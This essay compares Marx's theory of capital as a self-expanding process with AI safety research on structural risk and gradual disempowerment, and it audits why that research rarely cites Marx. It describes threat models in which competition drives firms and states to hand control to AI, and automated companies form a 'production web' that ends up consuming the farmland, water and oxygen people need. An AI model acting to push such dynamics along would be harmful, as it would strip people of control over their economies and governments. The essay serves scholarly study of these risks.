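# Why AI safety researchers rarely cite Marx

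## Marx on capital, AI safety on loss of control, and the missing citation

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of its literature concerns single systems that pursue the wrong goal, or that work properly but are used by malicious people. Since about 2014, researchers have also studied how competition among firms, states and AI systems could lead to an outcome that none of them would have chosen and that people can no longer undo.

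Karl Marx (1818–1883), the German philosopher and economist, made a similar claim about capital. He described it as a process with its own logic, which even its owners have to follow. Writers on AI risk almost never mention him. How odd this omission is depends on how much the two accounts have in common, and few readers will know both.

### Capital as a process

In everyday speech "capital" means a stock of something, usually money or machines. Marx used the word for a movement. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, which appeared in 1867, begins from two ways in which money and goods change hands. In one, a peasant sells corn and buys clothes with the money. Marx writes this as C–M–C: commodity, money, commodity. The peasant ends up with something different from what he started with, he wears it, and the matter is closed. In the other, a merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and resells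 it for £110. This is M–C–M, and on its face it is a strange thing to do, because the merchant finishes with the same kind of thing that he had at the start. Only the amount can differ. The proper formula is therefore M–C–M′, where

M′ = M + ΔM

and ΔM is the increment, here £10. Marx calls it surplus-value.

The peasant can stop exchanging once he has enough clothes, but the merchant has no natural stopping point. Whatever reason he had for turning £100 into £110 applies equally to turning £110 into more, since both are limited sums of money. If he spends the money on himself or locks it in a chest, it stops being capital. Marx remarks that money in a chest could lie there till doomsday without gaining a farthing. To keep it as capital, the merchant has to put it back into trade. At the same 10% return, with nothing withdrawn, £110 becomes £121, and £121 becomes £133.10. After n rounds,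 the original £100 has become £100 × 1.1ⁿ, and no number of rounds fulfils the purpose of the process. In a footnote, Marx credits Aristotle, who had already distinguished the art of running a household, which has a limit, from the art of making money, which has none.

Trading in cotton is the simplest case. A manufacturer goes through the same circuit with more steps, buying raw cotton, machinery and hours of labour and then selling yarn. A lender turns money directly into more money (M–M′). Marx argues that the increment comes from work that labourers do beyond what their wages cover. Economists have disputed that claim ever since, but one can follow the formula without accepting it.

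The phrase "automatic subject" comes from this same chapter, to which Micaloni (2024), in *Automatic subject*, traces the analogy between capital and a subject. English readers can easily miss the phrase because the 1887 translation has the weaker "automatically active character". "Subject" is used here in the philosophical sense of something that acts and stays itself as it changes, as opposed to an object, which is acted on. Value takes the form of money, then cotton, then money again, persisting and growing throughout. *Communisation and value form theory*, an essay in the Marxist journal Endnotes, describes value as a process "which dominates those who bear it". "Automatic" means that each round sets up the next, so nobody has to decide that the process should continue.

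In Marx's account, only the capitalist has thoughts and wishes. Capital has no mind, though Marx's language does get theological in places (he compares value and surplus-value to God the Father and God the Son). Marx is concerned with whose purpose the capitalist's thoughts serve. He says a person functions as a capitalist only in so far as he makes the growth of value his own aim, and to that extent he is "capital personified". The miser has the same passion but pursues it badly by keeping his money out of circulation, while the capitalist keeps reinvesting his.

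A merchant who is content with his £110 can retire, but Marx argues in several places that competition forces owners who stay in business to keep accumulating, whether or not they are greedy. Suppose one manufacturer finds a way to make an article with less labour. He can sell below the going price and still earn more on each piece than his rivals do. The rivals then have to adopt the method or lose their customers, and once all of them use it the extra profit disappears. Marx calls this pressure a "coercive law of competition". Competition also pushes firms to grow. Because the capital that a business needs keeps rising, Marx writes, the owner must keep extending his capital merely "in order to preserve it". Marx describes him as one wheel in a social mechanism. He grants that capitalists who have grown rich learn to enjoy luxury, and that some display even helps them get credit, but an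 owner who consumed everything would soon have no business.

Marx thought that competition enforces the laws of capital but does not explain them. He compared competition to the apparent motion of the planets, which makes sense only to someone who already knows how they really move.

Marx's best evidence for the coercion comes from employers. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked the government for a law to limit children's working hours. They wrote that they deplored the existing conditions but that no agreement among manufacturers could end them. Marx cites the petition to support his view that overwork does not depend on the "good or ill will" of the individual capitalist. He adds a case from Blackburn, where cotton had become expensive and the mill owners agreed to work shorter hours for a time. The wealthier owners used the drop in output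 to expand at the expense of the smaller ones. The smaller owners then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money to support them.

The two cases in the footnote show quite precisely what Marx meant, though they do not establish a law of history, and the potters may have had other motives for wanting a rule that bound their competitors. The employers disliked the outcome, said so, and could not escape it individually or by a gentlemen's agreement. In Marx's telling, outside compulsion did work, through the Factory Acts, which Parliament passed after decades of pressure from workers. Even then, some mill owners who obeyed the Act of 1833 complained to Parliament about competitors who broke it.

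### Structural risk and gradual disempowerment

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called the corresponding idea in AI policy structural risk, meaning harm that arises from incentives and competition among many actors, without an accident or a malicious user. Analysts at the time sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses the technology to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed also examining how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it, and how existing incentives shape the technology.

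The definition comes with a test, which is whether the danger would go down if one agent behaved differently. In a case of misuse, stopping the culprit helps a great deal, and in an accident, a more careful engineer would have prevented the harm. A structural risk stays about the same, because somebody else in the same position would do much the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. In a comment under the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

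Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war even though every train ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe admit that historians still argue about this. AI might have a comparable effect on nuclear deterrence. If better data processing let one state track another's submarines and missile launchers, the second state would have reason to strike early in a crisis, and war could follow without the use of autonomous weapons.

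The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 is the stronger case because investigators looked into it closely. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. More skilled engineers might have helped somewhat, but the pressure to switch off the brake would have remained.

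Within a country, regulators and courts can relieve such pressure by holding everyone to the same rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the problem is harder between states, which have no common authority above them. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who expected his country to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues took this line of thought much further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They describe a loss of control that doesn't require an AI system to deceive its makers and seize power, as one does in the more familiar story. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that an AI system does what people want, but Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions. Their six core claims are roughly as follows.

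1. People live with large systems, such as economies and governments, that they influence and that shape their future in turn. (Here the paper cites the sociologist Anthony Giddens.) At present these systems serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought.
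3. If AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of hold weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people have done.
5. The systems depend on one another, so that misalignment spreads. A company can turn wealth into influence over regulation, and favourable regulation into more wealth.
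6. If several systems drift together, people are likely to end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second half of claim 2, which the paper calls implicit alignment, the degree to which institutions serve people because they need people's labour and thought. It is hard to see because no one has ever lived without it, but two figures for the United States help. Consumer spending makes up nearly 70% of gross domestic product, and labour's share of GDP is near 60%. (These need not add up to 100% because the first divides GDP by who spends it and the second by who earns it.) The consumer spending share was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2024, according to *Shares of gross domestic product*, a series from FRED, the data service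 of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

Together, the figures show a loop. Firms need workers, so they pay them. Workers' households then spend most of what they earn, so firms that want to grow have to make things households want. This works even if nobody in any firm cares about human welfare. Kulveit and colleagues list consumer choice among the deliberate ways of steering the economy, but it depends on the implicit one, firms' need for workers. A household's influence on the market is limited by how much money it has, and most households get their money mainly from wages.

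Now let AI systems do the work more cheaply. A firm that keeps people in those jobs has higher costs than a rival that does not, so firms replace workers whether or not they would like to. Wages fall as a share of income, households have less to spend, and production turns towards whoever does have money, which might be other firms, the state or a small number of owners. That last step is not speculative in itself. In the annual version of the same series from FRED, consumer spending was 81.8% of GDP in 1932, in the depths of the Depression, and 62.7% in 1941, when the American government was rearming. The next year it fell much further. With a big enough buyer of another kind, an economy can move away from households quickly. (In 1942, of course, the buyer was an elected government, and it still needed all the workers it could get.)

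The labour figure can also support a more relaxed view. FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* begins at 62.8% in 1950 and reaches 64.5% in 1952. If the share today is near 60%, some seventy years of automation have lowered it by only a few percentage points. The reply is that earlier machines took over some tasks and made people better at the rest, whereas a technology that can do nearly all cognitive work might leave no such tasks for people. The series cannot settle this forecast because it covers only the past.

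A second doubt is that people will own the machines, so the economy will still serve human wants. But it would serve the wants of its owners, who may be few, and their property is secure only while a state protects it. Claim 5 matters here because the state also depends on implicit alignment. Governments have needed their people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. For most of history ordinary people had almost no say in how they were ruled, and liberal democracy arrived only around the time of the Industrial Revolution, which may be no coincidence. A government that could raise its revenue from automated firms and staff its offices and army with machines would have less reason to listen to its people. The same logic applies to culture, the paper's third domain, because people have so far made and passed on nearly all of it, and AI could come to do both.

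Marx's account of capital resembles the AI safety account of loss of control. The Staffordshire potters and the Uber engineers face much the same problem, since they can see the harm and would rather avoid it, but expect to lose to a competitor if they act alone. In both accounts, people built the system and keep it running through their daily choices, yet it does not follow their aims. Competition drives it by rewarding whoever does what the system favours and ruining whoever holds back. The system serves human needs only as far as it must, as when Marx's merchant has to find someone who wants cotton, or the firms in *Gradual Disempowerment* have to find workers and customers. No participant can easily leave, because an owner who stops accumulating, or a state that refuses to automate, mostly just makes room for another. The blogger Scott Alexander named this pattern Moloch in 2014, and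 many AI safety writers know it by that name. The two theories differ over class and exploitation, among other things, but a reader who knew only their outlines would think they were related.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

A resemblance between AI safety arguments and Marx's does not show that he influenced them. A missing citation is also weak evidence of anything, because authors leave out most of what they could cite. There are five main possible explanations for Marx's absence. Several could be true at once, and an author may not know which applied in their own case. The explanations can be tested because each should leave different evidence.

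- Independent invention means that AI safety writers reached the idea without taking it from Marx, either directly or through others. In that case their citations and their own recollections should lead back to other starting points, such as game theory or evolutionary biology, with no Marxist work anywhere along the chain.
- Inherited omission means that the writers borrowed from disciplines that had already stopped citing Marx. Their immediate sources should then be silent about him too, while the sources behind those, a step or two further back, turn out to have used him or argued with him.
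- Political coding means that readers take the name as a badge of allegiance, whatever argument comes with it. The same argument should then meet more hostility with Marx's name attached than without it, and discussions that mention him should slide towards communism and the Soviet Union.
- Audience management means that authors know of the connection and leave it out for the sake of the people they hope to persuade. One would expect them to mention Marx in blog posts, interviews and conversation, and to drop him in papers and briefings meant for officials or funders.
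- Real theoretical difference means that Marx's theory, looked at closely, is not the one that AI safety needs. People who know both should then be able to say where the theories conflict, and authors with nothing to lose by citing Marx should leave him out as often as the rest.

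## What the main texts on structural AI risk cite

All five explanations assume that Marx is missing. The simplest way to check is to go through reference lists, starting with the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025). Its related work section names as predecessors the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Dan Hendrycks and Andrew Critch. The paper cites work Critch wrote with David Krueger and a separate paper he wrote with Stuart Russell.

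Authors can be partial about their predecessors, so a critic's selection is a useful comparison. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which AI catastrophe unfolds slowly, lists accounts by Krook, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, by Kasirzadeh, and by Kulveit and colleagues. It then examines Kasirzadeh's paper and *Gradual Disempowerment* in detail, which suggests these two are fair examples of such accounts.

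In the count below, a text cites Marx if he is in its reference list, and mentions him in passing if he appears only in the running text. A text counts as not citing him only after a search of its complete reference list.

### Seventy references, none from before 1961

The list in *Gradual Disempowerment* has 70 entries. Marx is not one of them, and his name does not occur in the text either.

The paper cites a fair amount of social science. It cites Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist, for the observation that labour's share of income stays roughly constant, and Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) on the economics of AI and unemployment. Robin Hanson appears three times, once for a book about an economy of uploaded minds and twice for essays on "cultural drift". On the state, the paper draws on Charles Tilly for the point about taxpayers and soldiers, and on Margaret Levi, who studied why people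 comply with governments. It cites Anthony Giddens for the general point that people and institutions shape each other. Its main source on culture is the evolutionary theory of Boyd and Richerson.

The oldest of the paper's 70 references is a 1961 work by Kaldor. Only nine date from before 2000, and more than half are from 2020 or later. Marx is missing, as are Adam Smith and Max Weber. Malthus is missing too, although the paper mentions "Malthusian dynamics" and cites Korinek and Stiglitz for them. In the subsection on economics, history and sociology, where one would first look for Marx, the oldest work cited is from 2015.

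Kulveit and colleagues cite neither Marx nor other early social theorists such as Smith, Malthus and Weber, so a habit of citing recent work would be enough to explain Marx's absence from this paper. If they had cited the other three, one would suspect that they left Marx out for a reason specific to him.

The passage that most resembles Marx says that companies which keep strict human oversight will fall behind companies that hand control to AI. This is more or less what Marx called a coercive law of competition. Kulveit and colleagues cite no source for it, presumably because it seemed too familiar to need one. They do cite two business books in the same paragraph, one by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb and one by McAfee and Brynjolfsson, but for a different claim, that AI will become better at predicting markets and making decisions.

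The argument seems familiar to other people in the field. In February 2025, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, interviewed Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the article on structural risk and works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Dafoe explained how competition forces groups to adopt a technology that gives their rivals an advantage. Wiblin called this "very obvious", and later added that it was obvious to him because he had learnt it from books and perhaps as an undergraduate. People rarely look up who first made an argument they learnt in that way.

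Kulveit and colleagues leave out both Marx and Scott Alexander's 2014 essay on Moloch, which deals directly with competition that leaves everyone worse off. They do cite Alexander, but for "Ascended Economy", a lesser-known 2016 post about groups of automated companies that form self-sufficient sectors of the economy. The reputation of communism doesn't explain why the Moloch essay is missing. It may have been left out for a mundane reason, such as space or an oversight, and the same could be true of Marx.

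The authors also don't seem wary of social theory in general. They write that the problem will need economics, political science, sociology, cultural studies, anthropology and institutional theory, among other fields. But they set aside whether today's institutions are just, and say their claim concerns only how far these institutions give people what they want. Marx usually comes up in arguments about justice, so this narrower question gave them one less occasion to mention him.

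### The other texts

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible for them. It also contains what may be the most Marx-like story in AI safety, which makes it a likely place to find a citation of *Capital*. In this scenario, companies automate their internal work to move faster, and then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals also close faster. Eventually these companies form a closed loop, called a "production web". The loop doesn't need people to make things or buy them, so its companies no longer have a commercial reason to protect human well-being. In Marx's terms, this is M–C–M′ continuing without workers or human customers.

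*TASRA* lists 64 references, none of them to Marx. Two works on regulatory capture, the process by which an industry comes to control its regulator, make up much of the social science it cites. It also cites a study of how tobacco companies tried to undermine a system for tracking illicit cigarettes, and another of unemployment's effect on crime. All four appeared in 2001 or later. Most of the other references are computer science, AI safety and policy documents.

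A preference for recent work does not fully explain this list, because it also includes much older works. Critch and Russell cite "Darwin among the Machines", a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, four years before *Capital Volume One*. They also cite Karel Čapek's 1920 play about robots, two talks by Alan Turing and an article by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites the same letter by Butler, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) cites Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859).

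Writers on AI risk cite Victorian writers when the subject is machines or evolution, but tend to rely on recent social science when they discuss how firms and governments behave. One possible reason is that newcomers copy citations from earlier AI papers, which routinely cite Butler and Darwin as forerunners but not Marx. This would be a small example of inherited omission within AI safety itself.

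These texts draw on quite different theories to describe competition. Hendrycks relies on natural selection, citing work on cultural selection and on the levels at which selection operates. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) reuses much of that argument, so the two papers share a theoretical source. Kasirzadeh describes many smaller AI-related disruptions that wear down a society until some trigger makes it collapse. Her theory comes from systems analysis, including Jay Forrester's *World Dynamics* (1971) and research on cascading failures in power grids. She also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu and Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, a critical study of the industry. A reference to Marx would be least surprising in her paper.

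The newest papers have begun to cite this literature as a body. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) cites Kulveit and colleagues and two of the works they cite, one by Millidge and one by Leggett. It also uses Levitt and March's research on organisational learning and some experimental psychology. Authors who find their sources through earlier AI safety papers will repeat the gaps in those papers without deciding to.

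| Text | Search covers | Marx | Social theory cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Text and references | Absent | Economics of AI, state formation, structuration theory, cultural evolution |
| Critch and Russell | References | Absent | Regulatory capture |
| Leggett (conference poster) | Text and references | Absent | Hobbes and Smith, both named in the text only |
| Kasirzadeh | Not scored | – | Systems analysis, some economics and criticism of the AI industry |
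| Hendrycks | Not scored | – | Natural and cultural selection |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not scored | – | Natural selection |
| *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* | Not scored | – | Organisational learning |

The searches found no citation or mention of Marx in any text in the table, but they were limited. Only the first two rows are full papers with a score, and together they have 134 references. For *TASRA*, the search covered only the references, so the text itself could still mention him.

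The count also omits several relevant works: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the paper by Critch and Krueger (2020), the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) and later work by the *Gradual Disempowerment* team. Any of these might cite Marx. Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) is a forum post, and the 2019 article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe appeared on a website for general readers. A few links in pieces like these are hard to compare with a research paper's bibliography.

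A longer table would add less independent evidence than its length suggests, because the same few people wrote much of this literature. Krueger co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and the 2020 paper with Critch, who also co-wrote *TASRA*. Dafoe's list of publications includes the article with Zwetsloot, which *TASRA* cites, and four other works that *Gradual Disempowerment* cites. If one of these people has never thought of citing Marx, several rows of the table will show no citation of him. The two papers with complete searches don't cite Marx. The same is probably true of the literature as a whole, but that is still an impression.

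### A return that has to be reinvested

The entry closest to Marx in Kulveit and colleagues' list is Dominic Leggett's 2021 conference paper, *Feeding the Beast*. On the poster presenting it, Leggett claims that the corporate market economy may already be a dangerous superintelligence.

Leggett defines a computer broadly, as anything that turns inputs into outputs according to rules. It need not be electronic, since Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for the Analytical Engine was entirely mechanical. A market also fits the definition because it turns supply and demand into an allocation of goods. In Leggett's account, the main function of capital markets is to direct money to wherever it earns the highest return. That return then needs somewhere to be invested, so the market has to grow by extracting more resources, innovating, or putting a price on things that had none. Leggett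 concludes that such markets have "an inbuilt incentive to expand".

This is very nearly the story of Marx's cotton merchant, whose £110 has to go back into trade if it is to remain capital. But Leggett gives a different account of why the people inside the system go along with it:

- Limited liability lets investors pool large sums while risking only what they put in, so most shareholders care about the return and little else.
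- Company law requires managers to put shareholder value first, and anyone in the firm who pursues other goals may lose their job.
- Firms that earn the highest return attract more capital and expand, while the others do not.

Marx's argument, as the previous section described it, includes only the last of these. He did not need company law, because he thought competition was enough to bind an owner who ran his own business. Leggett's version depends more on particular rules, which legislators could in principle change. It also depends on how strictly courts enforce the duty to shareholders, which lawyers disagree about.

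Leggett next compares the market's behaviour with the drives that Bostrom expects in a superintelligent machine. The market preserves itself by influencing the media and by rewarding or punishing politicians. It also acquires resources and data, and has paid for the rapid improvement of computers. States protect human welfare to some degree, but companies can buy favourable regulation and use data about people's behaviour to manipulate politics and push down wages. The system therefore gives no weight to human life except where people are necessary for the return on capital. The same exception underlies what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment.

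The comparison with Bostrom's machine is the weakest part. Following rules is a weak test of whether something is a computer, and a system can compute without having a goal that it defends. Much of what Leggett describes as the market's self-preservation is lobbying by separate firms, which often want opposite things. This objection doesn't undermine the point about reinvestment, which requires only that investors seek returns and have somewhere to reinvest them.

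Leggett's poster, presented at an AI ethics conference, names Thomas Hobbes, who described the state as an artificial man, and Adam Smith, for the invisible hand. Its only listed reference is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It doesn't mention Marx, which is striking because it describes the endless reinvestment of capital. A poster has little space, though, and the nine-page paper behind it may well cite more sources.

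*Gradual Disempowerment* quotes Leggett at some length, including his description of corporations as machines that are much better than "individual capitalists" at obtaining a return to capital. Kulveit and colleagues had therefore read an argument about capital in nearly Marx's vocabulary, from an author whose poster had already dispensed with Marx.

### Marx behind the cited authors

Other entries in the list lead to Marx more directly. *Gradual Disempowerment* supports the first of its six core claims with one citation, to Giddens's *The Constitution of Society* (1984). Giddens's introduction describes the book as an extended reflection on Marx's remark that people make history, but not in circumstances of their own choosing. The citation therefore connects the claim to Marx through Giddens, but it is little evidence that anybody followed that connection. Kulveit and colleagues cite the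 whole book for one general sentence, as authors often do with a standard work.

A second citation route from the disempowerment paper to Marx runs through Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Dafoe cites the economist Robert Heilbroner's 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?*, which opens with Marx's line that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord, and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. Kulveit and colleagues also touch on this history when they cite Millidge, whose example is the English landed aristocracy losing power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

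Dafoe told 80,000 Hours about an older generation of scholars who wrote about technology as a force with a will of its own. He mentioned Langdon Winner, Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul, but not Marx. Winner, however, had written about Marx in *Autonomous Technology*, and read him as believing that technology was the main independent cause in history.

This is evidence for inherited omission, since the immediate source does not mention Marx in the interview while the works behind it discuss him. But those works mainly pass on his view of machines. The saying about the mills is about how a technology gives rise to a kind of society, not about money that must keep growing or owners who must keep up with their rivals.

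Dafoe arrived at something like the second of those ideas. Historians had objected that technology creates options but does not force anyone to take them, and he replied that military and economic competition forces people to take them. He told 80,000 Hours that this mechanism was his own contribution and that older theories of technology had lacked it. If he remembers correctly, the part of his theory that most resembles *Capital* did not come from the Marx he could have found in his sources.

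## Where structural AI risk got its ideas: economics, evolution and international relations

Dafoe remembers working out for himself how competition forces societies to adopt a technology. Economics, evolutionary biology and the study of international relations each already had an account of how rivals push one another into something none of them wants, and writers on AI risk drew on all three. Tracing these ideas to their sources shows where these writers could have encountered Marx and whether they did.

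### Wages, free riders and cheap copies

The oldest source is Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman and economist who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. Malthus argued that higher wages let workers raise more children. Those children grow up and compete for work, which drives wages down again even though each family acted sensibly.

Two works of the 1960s turned this kind of reasoning into a general tool. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why people with a common interest so often fail to act on it. Suppose a contribution of £10 produces £1,000 of benefit, spread evenly over 1,000 people. The group gains £990, but the contributor gets only £1 back, so he waits for others to pay. Economists call this free riding. The ecologist Garrett Hardin described a similar problem on a shared pasture in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968).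 A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the money it brings in and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. His neighbours make the same calculation until the grass is gone. Hardin was mainly worried about population growth, and his remedy was coercion that the people affected agree on beforehand, something like what the Staffordshire potters had petitioned for in 1863.

The economist Robin Hanson applied Malthus to machines. In a 1994 essay, he considered "uploads", computer copies of human minds that could work for a living. If running an upload costs $1 an hour and employers pay $20, making more copies is profitable until the wage falls close to $1. Malthus's workers needed many years to raise a competitor, but a computer might copy an upload in minutes. Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998), about a race to colonise space, takes the word "commons" from Hardin and adds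 selection, with the frontier going to whichever kind of colonist spreads fastest.

### Selection without biology

Richard Dawkins argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that natural selection favours genes that are good at getting copied, even if they don't help the animal carrying them. He extended the argument to culture, where tunes and beliefs spread from mind to mind as "memes".

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) applied evolutionary selection to uploads. In one scenario, uploads outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that do arithmetic or manage money better than they can. An upload that insists on doing these things itself is less efficient, and the others eventually outcompete it. The resulting economy could be very rich and contain nobody who is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work, because art,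 play and friendship no longer help anyone to compete.

Living standards have risen over the last two centuries despite Malthus, which Bostrom attributes to output growing faster than population. Population grew more slowly because people want fewer children than they could support, and because children take years to grow up. Uploads would remove the second limit, and selection could remove the first. Bostrom thinks the number of uploads could double in days. Even a doubling every month would multiply them by 4,096 in a year, and if the economy grew tenfold in that year, average income would still fall to about 1/410 of its earlier level. Colonising space would not help for long, since exponential population growth would soon outpace the growth in resources.

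Bostrom doubts that people who value conscious life could preserve it just by spending their own money. More productive rivals could rob them, openly or by influencing governments to pass unfair laws, and their own values might change over the generations. They would also face Olson's collective action problem, since a million people may all want conscious life to continue while each of them spends the money on something else.

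His solution is a "singleton", a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the top. A single country could tax the outsourcers and subsidise everyone else, but it would then lose ground to countries that did not. Selection would resume among countries, and a country that expected to fall behind could drop the policy in advance.

All this assumes that the things people value make them less productive. Bostrom grants that there is no strong reason to believe or reject this, and he only wants to weaken the belief that evolution will keep improving things. Some of his distinctions have lasted well, such as the one between being driven to extinction and holding a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot meet their basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may live well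 but no longer direct the economy.

Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies selection to ordinary AI products rather than uploads. It uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems seem to meet all three, since companies build different models, reuse code and data from earlier ones, and copy whatever sells.

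### States that cannot afford to hold back

Structural AI risk took from international relations the idea of competitors that no government can regulate. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz borrowed openly from the economics of firms. He argued that states have no authority above them and that those that neglect their own security suffer for it, so they come to imitate whichever states do well. The best-known result is the security dilemma, in which a state arms to defend itself, its neighbours cannot be sure of its intentions and arm as well, and all of them end up poorer and no safer.

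Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism added technology to this picture. Many historians and sociologists had come to reject determinism because close study of an invention usually shows people choosing among several designs. Dafoe answered that this may hold for a particular workshop or decade but not over centuries. In the long run, a society can reject a technology that would make it richer or stronger only while no rival can exploit the difference. He offered this as a microfoundation for determinism, which explains the large pattern by the choices and incentives that produce it.

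Japan illustrates Dafoe's mechanism, which requires only that rulers see what happens to weaker countries and adapt in time. Its rulers restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries and could safely let their weapons fall behind. American warships arrived in 1853. Within 25 years Japan had a railway, a conscript army and a new government that had abolished the privileges of the samurai. Nobody conquered Japan, so this was not natural selection in the strict sense, in which the losers die out. States disappear too rarely for that kind of selection to explain much.

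Zwetsloot and Dafoe turned this into questions about AI, such as whether it makes defensive and offensive actions harder to tell apart, or makes competition look winner-take-all. They worry about cyber operations, where a state that fears an attack has a reason to break into its rivals' networks first. They also invite social scientists and historians to join the field, because these scholars study how wars or segregation can come about without anyone intending them. The invitation could have included readers of Marx, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe complain that social scientists had been slow to take an interest in AI, with notable exceptions "especially within economics".

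### The production web

Paul Christiano's forum post "What failure looks like" (2019) already combines two of these lines of thought. In its first half, AI makes society much better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, such as profit, and people slowly lose the ability to steer towards anything else. In the second half, Christiano compares AI training to competitive economies and ecosystems, all three of which can produce patterns that expand their own influence. He calls the two outcomes a whimper and a bang, words that Bostrom had used to classify existential risks.

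Andrew Critch's work combines all three lines of thought. The production web, the closed loop of automated companies that *TASRA* describes, appeared earlier in a forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), which gives several versions of the story. In one, software replaces managers first and then engineers. In another, it replaces engineers first. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, whereas in the original version the companies bypass banks by using digital currencies. Governments that regulate strictly then lose business to those that do not, and relax their rules. Each version ends with machines using up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

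Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that reaches the same result whoever carries out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Changing the whole group's mind may be easier than stopping one member from going. The pressure to produce has the same effect in the production web. Critch describes it as a control loop that keeps the world on course by rewarding faster producers and eliminating slower ones.

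This is Marx's coercive law of competition in engineering terms. Critch warns against treating such a process as an agent, much as Marx's capital has no mind of its own. He does not think making each AI system safe will be enough, and wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. One objection is that a company whose AI truly served its shareholders would compete just as hard and then pass the proceeds on to them, so people would still benefit. That may be right for shareholders, provided they can still tell what their company is doing, but people who own no shares would benefit less.

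Critch's list of forerunners to his idea includes work on AI companies that cut safety standards in a race, Scott Alexander's "ascended economy", Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, and *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow's study of tightly coupled technologies. He also lists Zwetsloot and Dafoe, though he thinks they pay too little attention to the feedback loops that keep a bad structure in place. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes one of its ideas, in a footnote, as essentially the same as Critch's.

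By 2025, Kulveit and colleagues could find most of the ideas they needed within AI safety. They cite Hanson on how cheaply AI labour can be copied, and Christiano on why people could not oversee so much of it. They also explain how competition can favour AI before it is able to do the work. Workers who expect AI to take over a skill stop learning it, firms stop training people in it, and investment shifts to AI, which makes the expectation more likely to come true.

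### Marx, Malthus and Darwin

Marx is not a source in this sequence, but he argued against the people at the start of it. In *Capital* he called Malthus's essay schoolboyish and accused him of plagiarism. His serious objection was that each form of society has its own law of population, so there is no natural one. He thought that under capitalism, machinery keeps putting people out of work, and the unemployed hold wages down however few children workers have. Kulveit and colleagues describe workers losing their wages to machines, which is closer to Marx than to Malthus. Hanson's uploads fit both accounts because they are both machines and a growing population.

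Darwin took the struggle for existence from Malthus, whom he read in 1838. Marx read *On the Origin of Species* in 1860 and told his collaborator Friedrich Engels that it contained the basis in natural history for their view. Two years later he remarked that Darwin had rediscovered English society, with its competition and Malthusian struggle, among animals and plants. In 1873 he sent Darwin a copy of *Capital*. Darwin thanked him but left most of the pages uncut.

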